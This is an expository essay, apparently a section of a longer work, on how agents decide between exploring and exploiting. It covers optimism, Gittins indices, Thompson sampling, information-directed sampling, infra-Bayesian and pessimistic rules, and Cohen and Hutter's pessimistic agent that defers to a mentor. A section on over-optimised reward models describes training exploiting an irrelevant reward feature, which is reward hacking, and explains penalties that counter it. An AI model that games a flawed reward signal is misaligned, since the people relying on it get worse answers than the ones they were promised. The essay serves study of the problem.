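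The theorem's proof assumes that looking loses the agent nothing and doesn't alter what the acts would achieve, and that the agent will respond rationally to what it sees. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false". Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, argue that the sound advice is to make one's act depend on the answer to a question, and that looking first is rational only when it is a way to do this. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem doesn't hold for agents with imprecise probabilities under the plausible decision theories for them. Good's result therefore can't simply be applied to Sunehag and Hutter's optimist, which acts on a whole set of probability distributions. None of these limits affects the one-day trial, where the agent has precise credences and the only loss is the yield.

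### How the number of days changes the answer

Suppose T days remain and the agent's credence that the new method works is p. Keeping the old method yields 0.6T. Trying the new one yields T if it works and 0.6(T − 1) if it doesn't, so a trial is worthwhile when

pT + (1 − p) × 0.6(T − 1) > 0.6T,

which simplifies to

p > 0.6 / (0.4T + 0.6).

| Days left | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
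| 2 | 43% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 100 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.15% |

With one day left, the new method is worth trying only if it has the higher expected reward for that day. With 100 days left, one success makes up for many failed trials, because a success adds 0.4 a day for the rest of the period, while a failure loses 0.6 once.

A long horizon can therefore make a calibrated agent look like an optimist. If it faces many 100-day problems in which the new method has a 2% chance of working, it will try the new method every time and fail in 98 cases out of 100. It would still give the correct probability if asked, and it gains about 0.2 per problem on average. The threshold holds only if the agent can go back to the old method the next day.

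### The Gittins index

The calculation is easy here because one day is enough to settle the question. It is harder for a new medical treatment, which might fail on the first patient and still be the better one, so a full plan has to cover every sequence of successes and failures. John Gittins and David Jones found an exact solution to many such problems in 1974. Scully and Terenin (2025) explain in *The Gittins Index* that the solution works by comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one.

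In the 100-day problem, the equivalent certain option is the steady yield s at which the agent would be indifferent about the trial. Replacing 0.6 with s in the calculation above gives

s = pT / (1 + p(T − 1)).

When p is 0.1 and T is 100, s is about 0.917. The new method is worth trying in place of any known method that yields less than that a day, even though the new method yields only 0.1 a day on average. With one day left, s falls to 0.1.

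Gittins's own index is for an agent that has no fixed end date and discounts rewards by a constant factor per round. An option's index is the highest average reward per round that the agent can expect from playing it before stopping at the best time, with later rewards and later rounds both discounted. The agent always plays the option with the highest index. This rule is optimal if the agent plays one option at a time, the options are independent, and each changes only when played.

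*Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) tabulates the index for treatments that either succeed or fail. The agent initially regards every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely and uses a discount factor of 0.99.

| Record so far | Expected success rate | Gittins index |
|---|---|---|
| Never tried | 0.50 | 0.8699 |
| 1 success, 2 failures | 0.40 | 0.6726 |
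| 5 successes, 5 failures | 0.50 | 0.6504 |

The agent would give the next patient an untried treatment rather than one it knows succeeds 86% of the time. It also prefers the treatment that has worked for one of three patients to the one that has worked for five of ten, although it expects the first to do worse on the next patient. The index exceeds the expected success rate by the value of what the agent may learn, which is 0.3699 for the untried treatment.

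An agent with a fixed number of patients needs a modified index, which is usually close to optimal. Villar and colleagues give the untried treatment an index of 0.8558 with 80 patients left, 0.8107 with 40 and 0.5 with one. By the time 40 remain, the treatment with five successes in ten has come to rank slightly above the one with one success in three, with an index of 0.6075 compared with 0.6067.

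They also simulated trials with 148 patients and two treatments that succeeded 30% and 50% of the time. The Gittins index cured 70.2 patients on average, close to the 74 expected if everyone had received the better treatment. Auer and colleagues' optimistic upper-confidence-bound rule cured 66.0. A greedy rule cured 67.8, but its results varied far more. Equal random assignment cured 59.2. However, trials using the Gittins index detected the difference between the treatments only 36% of the time, compared with about 80% for both the optimistic rule and random assignment. The index counts the benefit of evidence only to patients within the problem, so the optimistic rule's extra exploration may be worthwhile if people outside the trial will use the results.

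It can even be best to try a less likely option first. Scully and Terenin give an example in which an agent already has a prize of 10 and may pay 1 to open either of two boxes. Box A contains 14 with probability 1/2, box B contains 18 with probability 1/5, and otherwise they are empty. The agent can keep only one prize. If it could open just one box, A would be better, with an expected total of 11 after the fee, against 10.6 for B. But if it can open the other box when the first is empty, the expected total is 11.3 starting with A and 11.4 starting with B. The indices give the right order without comparing these sequences. A's index is the sure prize g at which opening A would bring no expected gain, so (14 − g)/2 = 1 and g = 12. For B, (18 − g)/5 = 1 and g = 13.

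### Thompson sampling

A much simpler Bayesian method goes back to the statistician William Thompson in 1933. It needs credences but no long-range planning for simple repeated choices:

1. The agent draws one world-model at random, with probabilities equal to its credences.
2. It takes the action that would be best if that model were true.
3. It observes the result and updates its credences.
4. It draws again.

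It therefore takes each action with a probability equal to its credence that the action is best. In the 100-day problem, the agent has a 10% chance each morning of trying the new method. It waits nine days on average, and each day of delay loses 0.4 if the method works. Its expected total is about 63.10, compared with 63.46 for an agent that tries the method at once. Under Thompson sampling, the chance of trying the new method also doesn't depend on how many days are left. On the last day, an agent that still hadn't tried it would have a 10% chance of doing so, even though the new method has an expected yield of 0.1 and the old one yields 0.6 for certain.

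### When the best move is an inferior action

Unlike an expected-value agent, optimists and Thompson samplers take only actions that might turn out to be the best. This keeps them from wasting time on hopeless options, but it is a weakness when a hopeless option would be very informative. For example, a blood test cures nobody, but doctors order it because it tells them which treatment to give.

Russo and Van Roy (2017), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, describe a simple case. An agent has, say, 100 ordinary actions, numbered 1 to 100. One of them always gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, and each is equally likely to be the good one. Another action, the revealing action, gives a reward of 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the good action. If the reward is 0.01, the good action is number 50. Trying the revealing action once is enough to find the good action,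 but its reward is never more than 0.5.

An optimist imagines that some ordinary action yields 1, which is more than the revealing action could yield, and tries that ordinary action. A Thompson sampler draws a world-model in which some ordinary action yields 1, and tries that action too. Each failure rules out one action, so each agent fails 49.5 times on average before it succeeds, losing 1 each time. An agent that starts with the revealing action loses less than 1 in total. An expected-value agent would choose the revealing action even with one round left, because that action yields about 0.026 on average and an ordinary action yields 0.01. The optimist does badly here because it compares best cases and ignores how unlikely they are.

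Russo and Van Roy call this example somewhat contrived and give a more practical one, in which a shop has a new customer who is one of 100 types. The shop can show ten products at a time. Once it knows the customer's type, it should show only products for that type, so an optimist or a Thompson sampler shows ten products for a single type on each visit and learns about only that type. If the customer always picks out and praises a product of the right type, a shop that shows products for ten different types on each visit needs at most ten visits to identify the customer's type.

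Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016), in *The End of Optimism?*, found the same problem in linear bandits, which are among the simplest tasks where one action tells an agent about another. Each action has a list of known features, and its average payoff is the sum of those features multiplied by unknown weights. The agent sees payoffs with random noise, here with a standard deviation of 1. A version of their example has three actions and two weights, which are really 1 and 0:

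| Action | Features | True average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 |
| C | (0.9999, 0.0016) | 0.9999 |

A is the best action, but the agent has to make sure that C is not better, which it would be if the second weight were above 0.0625. The agent can measure that weight directly by playing B, which loses 1 each time. Over n rounds, it needs about 512 ln n plays of B to reliably tell 0 from 0.0625 despite the noise, for a total loss of about 512 ln n. If it plays C instead, it must detect a difference of 0.0001, which takes about 200 million × ln n plays. Each play loses 0.0001, so the total loss is about 20,000 ln n.

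With a typical confidence margin, an optimist stops playing B after about 8 ln n plays, because B is clearly not the best action. That is far too few plays to settle the question about C, so the optimist has to learn the rest by playing C, and loses almost 20,000 ln n in all. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that a suitable choice of C can make the ratio between an optimist's regret and the lowest achievable regret arbitrarily large. They give a similar argument for Thompson sampling.

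This doesn't contradict the guarantees for optimistic algorithms, which concern the worst case over all tasks. Both methods are close to optimal by that standard. Lattimore and Szepesvári's result also concerns the limit as the number of rounds grows, so it doesn't show that an optimist will do badly in a short task.

### Information-directed sampling

Russo and Van Roy propose a rule that can choose an inferior action for what it reveals. For each way of choosing an action, including random mixtures, the agent calculates

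(expected regret this round)² / information gained about which action is best.

The agent makes the choice with the lowest ratio of squared expected regret to information gain. The information gain is the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With 100 equally likely candidates, the agent starts with log₂ 100, or about 6.64, bits of uncertainty. The revealing action removes all of it and has an expected regret of 0.97, so its ratio is about 0.14. An ordinary action removes only about 0.08 bits and has an expected regret of 0.99, so its ratio is about 12. The agent therefore takes the revealing action, then plays the best action from the next round on.

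The rule counts only information about which action is best. A shop that can show its entire range at once doesn't need to know a customer's second and third favourites, so an agent following the rule wouldn't give anything up to learn them. An agent that sought information about everything unknown might keep hiding the favourite product just to learn what the customer would buy instead.

In simulations, information-directed sampling also did better than upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling on standard problems that have no revealing actions. *Asymptotically Optimal Information-Directed Sampling* (Kirschner, Lattimore and colleagues, 2020) develops a version that reaches the lowest achievable long-run regret in linear bandits. An agent using this version is still optimistic about how good the best action may be, because it estimates how much an action loses by comparing that action's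 estimated payoff with the highest upper confidence bound of any action. But it can choose an action other than the one with the highest bound.

### What exact planning requires

Russo and Van Roy designed information-directed sampling to plan only one round ahead because they consider it generally infeasible to compute, or even store, the best Bayesian policy. According to a formula from Villar and colleagues, standard planning for 100 patients takes about 1.1 billion calculations with three treatments and 16 trillion with five. The Gittins index takes 4,851 calculations however many treatments there are, because it evaluates each one separately. *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* (2019) provides free software for common kinds of reward and argues that computation is no longer an obstacle in those cases. But most tasks don't meet the conditions for using the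 index. For example, a robot's actions change its surroundings, and one treatment's results may be evidence about another.

A programmer can shorten the calculation by having the agent plan only a few steps ahead, but the agent then explores too little. An agent that has 100 days left but always plans for two will try a method only if it has at least a 43% chance of success, so it will never try one with a 10% chance. Sunehag and Hutter mention a Bayesian program that had this problem. A discount factor of 0.99999 would have required plans about 100,000 steps long, but the program could search only to the end of the current game. Its designers made up for this with random exploratory moves.

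An agent that looks only one step ahead can fail even when it knows how many rounds remain. In an example from Russo and Van Roy, one option gives a reward of 1 half the time, and another gives the same reward either three-quarters or one-quarter of the time. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.2 to the higher rate. A single success would raise its estimate of the second option's average reward only to 0.46, so it would still return to the first option. It therefore sees no value in trying the second option once and never does, although two successes in a row would raise the estimate to about 0.60. If the higher rate is correct, the agent loses an average of 0.25 every round.

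Exact planning also depends on the prior, the credences the agent starts with. The overconfident agent described earlier gave the new method only a 1% chance, which was below the 1.5% threshold. By its own credences, it was right to skip the trial that could have corrected it, whereas an optimist would have run the trial.

A prior can also make an expected-value agent optimistic enough to explore. Sunehag and Hutter point out that the agent in their corridor, which stayed in the first room when its discount factor was 0.9, would set off if it also gave enough credence to a world-model with a very high reward at the end. A 5% credence in a reward of 10 per step would be enough, with the rest divided equally between the original two models. Sunehag and Hutter also prove that a Bayesian agent eventually acts almost as well as possible if it gives the true world-model some credence and, from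 some point on, never expects less than the best reward achievable in the true world. Giving the true model some credence isn't enough alone, as the agent with the 1% credence shows.

### Optimism as a cheap approximation

Bayesians can reply that optimism is useful because it approximates the plan they would follow if they could compute it. Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, proves a precise version of this for options with normally distributed payoffs. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, an option's Gittins index approaches

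μ + σ × Φ⁻¹(γ),

where μ is the agent's estimate of the option's average payoff, σ is the standard deviation of its uncertainty about that average, and Φ⁻¹(γ) converts γ into a number of standard deviations. At γ = 0.999 this number is about 3.1, and the formula gives the 99.9th percentile of what the agent thinks the average payoff might be. That is an upper confidence bound. A sufficiently patient Bayesian therefore ranks options much as an optimist does.

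The approximation is poorer for less patient agents. For the untried treatment in Villar and colleagues' table, the 99th percentile is 0.99 and the Gittins index is 0.87. Russo's theorem doesn't cover this kind of payoff, but the example gives an idea of the size of the gap. Russo notes that the Gittins index depends on the noise in each observation and the time left to use what the agent learns, while upper confidence bounds do not. Upper confidence bounds can lead to wasteful exploration if the payoffs are noisy and the task is short.

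Kolter and Ng showed in 2009 that, in Markov decision processes, an agent with a suitable bonus comes close to the best Bayesian policy after a limited number of steps. Their bonus shrinks faster than the usual one, which is proportional to 1/√n. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey of the field, points out that such an agent may never find the policy that is best in the true world. This is because the agent aims for the Bayesian policy, which stops testing an option when further tests no longer seem worthwhile.

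Anyone who gives this reply accepts much of the optimist's practical case. An agent in a complicated world can't compute the plan that Bayesians recommend, so it needs some rule for exploring, and an optimistic rule often works well and takes little computation. The corridor example also suggests that a designer who doubts the agent's prior or planning range may have to build in optimism deliberately.

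But the reply gives the optimist no reason to think that untried options are better than the evidence suggests. It also relies on expected value to decide when to use the rule. An optimistic agent should explore less as its time runs out, and it should consider actions that can't be the best but would reveal which one is, but neither of these corrections follows from assuming the best.

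## The case for assuming the worst

An expected-value agent needs a credence in every world-model, and sometimes the evidence doesn't settle what that credence should be. Daniel Ellsberg, an American decision theorist, described a simple case. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball. A person first chooses between bets 1 and 2, and then between bets 3 and 4:

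| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet 2 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Bet 3 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Bet 4 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. No single credence in black explains both choices, because the first makes sense only if it is below 1/3 and the second only if it is above 1/3. Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms forbid this pattern, made the same choices when Ellsberg tested him.

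Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, concluded that many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than they estimate, without actually expecting the worst. A minority had the opposite preferences, which he considered just as reasonable. His examples therefore suggest that caution about unknown odds is permissible, but not that it is required.

### The lowest expected value

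In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler published a rule that fits the majority's choices. The agent has a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. It calculates each option's expected utility under every distribution in the set, and picks the option whose lowest figure is highest. If utility equals payoff, bet 1 is worth 33.3 and bet 4 is worth 66.7 whatever the urn contains. Bet 2 could be worth as little as 0, if there are no black balls, and bet 3 as little as 33.3, if there are no yellow ones. The agent therefore takes bets 1 and 4. Hurwicz's rule, applied directly to the payoffs, ranks all four bets equally, since each pays 100 at best and 0 at worst.

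Gilboa and Schmeidler derived their rule from axioms about preferences, two of which matter most. Uncertainty aversion requires that if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. Bets on black and on yellow each have a lowest expected value of 0, but an equal mixture of them is a hedge, because it pays 50 on either colour and is worth 33.3 whatever the proportions. Certainty-independence requires that mixing each of two options with the same sure payoff doesn't change which one the agent prefers. The usual axiom requires this for mixtures with any option at all, which rules out Ellsberg's pattern. A prize on yellow hedges a bet on black but not a bet on red, so a cautious person who prefers red has a reason to switch to black when that prize is added to both bets.

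The theorem doesn't determine how large the set should be, and the agent's behaviour depends heavily on its size. In the 100-day problem, if the agent thinks the new method has between a 5% and 20% chance of working, a trial is worth at least 61.4. That is more than the 60 from the old method, so the agent tries it. If the range is 1% to 20%, the lowest value is 59.8 and the agent keeps the old method. An agent that assumes the worst probability in its range can be much less timid than one that compares only the worst outcomes.

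### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism extends the worst-case rule to agents that learn. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, 2020) presents it as a solution to a weakness in Bayesian learning, which works reliably only if the agent gives some credence to the true world-model. An agent can't do this if the world is more complicated than anything it can represent, which is always the case when the world contains the agent.

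In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb (2025) describes a Bayesian who assumes that a series of coin flips comes from a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. The series is actually one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After 15 flips, ten of them tails, the Bayesian gives a probability of 11/17, or about 65%, that the next flip will be tails, but the next 16 flips are all heads. The Bayesian makes the same kind of error at the end of every run, so the errors never stop.

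An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, which allows the agent to leave open whatever it can't model. Gelb shows how this could protect the agent from an opponent who has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have the answer yes or no, and chooses which one to ask. A bettor wins 1.1 for a right answer and loses 1 for a wrong one. A Bayesian who expects to be right half the time accepts, for an expected gain of 0.05. But an opponent who can predict the Bayesian's answers will ask a question the Bayesian gets wrong whenever there is one. The Bayesian then wins only when it would get both questions right, which happens a quarter of the time, so it loses 0.475 per bet on average. An infra-Bayesian considers every way in which the choice of question could be related to the answers, finds that the worst case is a loss, and declines. Gelb argues that a Bayesian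 could avoid the loss only by making the odd assumption that its answer affects the truth. But a Bayesian who suspected the opponent of choosing questions this way could also decline, so the example matters mainly for agents that can't anticipate every such possibility.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small infra-Bayesian agent and measured the benefits and drawbacks of preparing for the worst. Their agents choose repeatedly between two options that give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, without knowing which is which. In a "risky" world, the option with the higher chance of reward also occasionally loses the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world and prepares for the worse case, while the Bayesian agents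 start with a probability that the world is risky.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, credence 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, credence 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, credence 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

An agent that assumes the worst does no better than a Bayesian agent with a well-calibrated prior. Pessimism protects an agent whose prior is badly wrong, but it makes the agent perform much worse than it could when the world is mostly safe. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how likely the prior is to be wrong, which is itself a question about probability.

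In another test by Aryal and colleagues, each option's chance of paying out could change at every step, for reasons unknown to the agent. The chance ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 for the first option and from 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always took the second option, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4, and would keep taking it however often the first option paid more. Aryal and colleagues defend this because an adversary could be making the first option look attractive, but if there is no adversary, the agent is ignoring useful evidence.

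### Selection error

Another argument for pessimism doesn't depend on adversaries or unknowable odds. Suppose an agent estimates the values of ten equally good options, with normally distributed errors that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the ten is about 1.5 too high on average, because the agent picks the option with the largest positive error. With 100 options, the winner is overrated by about 2.5, and with 1,000 by about 3.2. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

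If the options are equally good, the agent is disappointed but loses nothing by its choice, but it does lose when some estimates are much less reliable than others. Suppose one option is well tested and has a known value of 1, while nine barely tested ones have a true value of 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 1. An agent that picks the highest estimate chooses the good option only if all nine errors are below 1, which happens 21% of the time. A pessimist that first subtracts two standard deviations from each estimate chooses wrongly only if one of the nine errors is above 3, which happens about 1% of the time. An optimist that adds two standard deviations will almost certainly choose a bad option.

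An optimist that can keep trying options will soon find out that the nine are bad, but one that must commit based on its existing estimates will not, so the overestimates do lasting damage.

A Bayesian agent can correct selection error without being pessimistic. If the true values of the options vary as much as the errors do, around a mean of 0, the agent should halve every estimate, and its estimate of the option it picks will then be right on average. But this correction requires a reasonably accurate prior, while a pessimistic agent needs only an idea of how large the errors may be.

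### Learning from a fixed record

A hospital may have years of treatment records but no permission to experiment. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent has to find a good policy from a record like this, without trying anything itself. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that optimism is counterproductive here, because it leads to confident choices of actions that the data say little about. The standard approach is therefore to reverse the sign of the exploration bonus and choose the option with the highest

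lower confidence bound = observed mean − margin of error.

Suppose 280 of 400 patients recovered with treatment A and all four patients recovered with treatment B. By the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound, subtracting √(ln 20 / (2n)) from a treatment's observed recovery rate, where n is its number of patients, gives a lower bound that has at most a 5% chance of being above the true rate.

| | Recovery rate | Margin | Lower bound | Upper bound |
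|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Treatment B | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 1.61 |

Both an optimist and an agent that goes by the averages choose B, while the pessimist chooses A.

*Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (2022) gives a short proof that choosing the option with the highest lower bound limits the agent's loss. As long as the bounds hold, the chosen option's true value is at least its lower bound, which is at least as high as the best option's lower bound. The agent's loss is therefore at most the best option's true value minus that option's lower bound, which is at most twice the best option's margin. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) extends the result to goals other than the average reward, such as avoiding very bad outcomes.

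If A is the best treatment, the pessimist loses at most 0.12, however wrong its estimate for B is. Adding 50 treatments with four patients each would barely change this, although the margins would have to be somewhat wider for all the bounds to hold at once. An agent that picks the highest average has no such protection, because each new treatment is another chance for a worse option to look best by luck. But if B is the best treatment, the bound on the pessimist's loss is twice B's margin, or 1.22, which makes the guarantee worthless. The guarantee for the pessimistic rule in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) therefore depends on what share of the record concerns the best option. If that share is a tenth, the record must contain at least about 500 trials.

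*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) applied the idea to tasks with many steps. Its method computes the value of each action by working backwards from the last step, and at every step it subtracts a penalty that is larger where there is less data. A plan that passes through several unfamiliar situations collects several penalties, so the agent chooses it only if it otherwise looks much better than a familiar plan. The agent therefore does the best it can with what others have already tried. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes pessimism as keeping an agent within the existing data and optimism as leading it beyond that data.

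### Over-optimised reward models

Selection error also affects the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a language model's answers, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains to get high scores from it. These scores are estimates, and training searches a vast number of possible answers for the highest ones. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower performance as measured by a better one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that the gap between estimated and true reward grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the resulting answers may be repetitive, far too long or exaggerated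 in style.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers, whose true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The untrained model gives these answers with probabilities 49%, 49% and 2%. The reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times an irrelevant feature. Suppose this feature is 1 for the third answer and 0 for the others, so the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(reward/λ), then rescales the results so they add up to 1. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

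| | Share of third answer | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| λ = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| λ = 0.01 | 99.9% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Moderate optimisation improves the answers, but strong optimisation makes them worse than they were before training, even though the reward keeps rising. A pessimist would lower the third answer's reward because the reward model was trained on few answers like it. A penalty of 0.2 would reduce that reward to 0.44, and strong optimisation would then favour the first answer, which is the best.

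To do this, a programmer needs to know where the reward model is unreliable. One option described in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the main ways of combining such scores come from a single formula:

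adjusted reward = −k × ln(average of e^(−r/k)),

where r is the score from each model and k sets the degree of caution. If two models score an answer 0.9 and 0.1, a very large k gives their average, 0.5, and a k close to zero gives the lower score, 0.1. With k at 0.2, the adjusted reward is about 0.23, so an answer that both models score 0.3 would be preferable. Reversing both minus signs turns the formula into a rule for optimists.

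Other methods look for unfamiliar answers rather than disagreement. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a penalty by assuming the worst reward model within a certain distance of the estimated one. The penalty is larger for answers whose internal representation differs from those common in the earlier training data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adapts random network distillation, which supplies the novelty bonus for exploring agents, to make a system cautious when it generates many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. The paper proves that this caution improves on choosing by score alone, but only in a simplified model of language and rewards.

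These penalties help only with errors that the uncertainty estimate can detect. If people slightly prefer long answers and all the reward models learn to overrate length, the models will agree and long answers will look familiar, so none of the penalties will apply.

### A pessimist with a mentor

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter designed a pessimistic agent for a harder problem, which is to avoid disasters that its designers haven't thought of. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, the agent updates its credences as a Bayesian does, over a possibly infinite list of world-models. Its degree of pessimism is a number β (beta) between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent does the following:

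1. It ranks the world-models from most to least probable.
2. It keeps models from the top of the list until their combined credence exceeds β.
3. It finds the policy whose lowest expected reward among these models is highest.
4. It either follows this policy or lets a mentor, such as a human, choose the action.

For example, suppose a program that controls a chemical reactor can use a new setting or the usual one, and has four world-models. In the third, the new setting damages the reactor. In the fourth, the usual setting is slowly wearing out a valve.

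| World-model | Credence | Value of new setting | Value of usual setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

If β is 0.85, the first two models are enough, since their credences add up to 0.90. Under those models, the new setting is worth at least 0.70 and the usual one at least 0.60, so the agent picks the new setting. If β is 0.95, the agent has to include the third model, which brings the total to 0.98. The worst case then drops to 0.10 for the new setting and 0.50 for the usual one, so the agent picks the usual setting. An agent that maximizes expected value would choose the new setting, which has an expected value of 0.77, compared with 0.58 for the usual one.

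More pessimism doesn't always make the agent more cautious in the ordinary sense. If β is 0.99, the agent includes the fourth model, the usual setting's worst case falls to 0.05, and the agent goes back to the new setting. With enough models on the list, almost any action can have a terrible worst case.

The mentor compensates for the agent's reluctance to try anything new. To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behaviour, according to its credences, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve in that world. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random amount. Suppose β is 0.95, so the agent's worst-case value is 0.50, and it draws the first world-model and a model in which the mentor uses the new setting, which is worth 0.90. If the random amount is equally likely to be anything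 between 0 and 2, the agent has a 20% chance of deferring. It also defers whenever its own worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's probability of deferring to the mentor approaches zero and that its policy becomes at least as good as the mentor's. The agent's policy can also become better than the mentor's, as in one of their examples, where the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

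Their main safety theorem covers any event that a program can recognise from the history of actions and observations within certain limits of time and memory. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never cause that event unless it has already happened. The designers don't have to describe the event, or even think of it.

The proof pairs the true world-model with a "twin" that makes the same predictions until the event happens, after which the twin predicts a reward of zero forever. Until then, both models fit every observation equally well, so the ratio of the agent's credences in them stays the same. If β is high enough, the twin stays among the models the agent considers. Any action that would cause the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor.

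The probability that the agent causes the event for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the agent's initial credence in the true world-model and c is the ratio of the twin's credence to that of the true model. If w is 0.1 and c is 0.01, β must be at least 0.99999 to keep this probability below 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while at the start, which should raise w. If it rises to 0.9, a β of about 0.9999 is enough. More complicated events generally have a smaller c and need a β even closer to 1.

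The theorem applies to good and bad events alike. The first cure for a disease is also an unprecedented event, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably leave it to the mentor.

### What the pessimist gives up

In the 100-day problem, where the new method has a 10% chance of working, this caution means giving up the expected gain from a trial. Cohen and Hutter's agent never tries the new method on its own. If β is below 0.9, it considers only the world-model in which the method fails. Otherwise it considers both models and keeps the old method, which has the slightly better worst case. A pessimist can reply that a mentor can run the trial, and that an agent with only a fixed record couldn't run it anyway. This reply doesn't help an agent that works alone and can experiment with little to lose, but it is stronger where one bad experiment could do permanent harm.

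Extreme pessimism has also performed poorly in practice. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which Chris Gaskett found that maximising the worst possible return did more harm than good. Such an agent assumes the worst luck as well as the worst world, so it values an action at 0 even if the action has a 99.9% chance of giving a reward of 1 and otherwise gives 0. Cohen and Hutter's agent uses the expected reward within each world-model, so it would value the same action at 0.999 if all the models it considers agree on those odds. Its designers can also make it less pessimistic by lowering β. But the safety theorem requires β to be very close to 1, and the reactor example suggests that the agent may then find a disastrous model for every action and have to keep asking the mentor.

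Relying on a mentor has drawbacks. The theorem doesn't rule out the mentor causing a disaster. It guarantees only that the agent will eventually do as well as the mentor, and it sets no limit on how long this will take. If the mentor never tries a useful new method, the agent may never learn about it. But Cohen and Hutter's design requires less of the mentor than designs in which a person watches the agent and steps in to prevent accidents, because the mentor only has to act safely. A person watching the agent may fail to recognise a complicated series of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would be very unlikely to carry it out themselves.

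Finally, no computer could run the ideal pessimistic agent, which has to update its credences in an enormous class of world-models and find the policy with the best worst case. No computer could run the ideal Bayesian agent either, and designers can approximate both. Lower confidence bounds and penalties on uncertain rewards are practical ways to approximate pessimism, but the theorem about unprecedented events doesn't carry over to them.

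Infra-Bayesians face a similar difficulty. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies repeated choices in which even the true hypothesis only narrows down what each action may lead to, and the agent tries to earn as much as the best action would guarantee. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for a version of this problem with linear rewards and constraints, and the algorithm's regret grows roughly as the square root of time. It also proves that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, which means that an efficient algorithm for any of them would also solve a large family of problems for which no efficient algorithm is known.

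## The case for believing one will succeed at long and difficult tasks

In the 100-day problem, the agent's beliefs don't affect whether the new method works. But when someone sets out to write a novel or give up smoking, their chance of success depends partly on how long and how hard they try, which depends partly on how likely they think they are to succeed. Several philosophers have argued that such a person may reasonably put their chance of success above the usual success rate.

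### Beliefs that help to make themselves true

*Self-Verifying Beliefs* (Lee, 1999) quotes the philosopher William James's example of a climber in the Alps who can escape from a dangerous spot only by making a terrible leap, and who has never tried anything like it. A confident climber jumps well, while one who mistrusts himself hesitates until he is exhausted, jumps in despair and falls.

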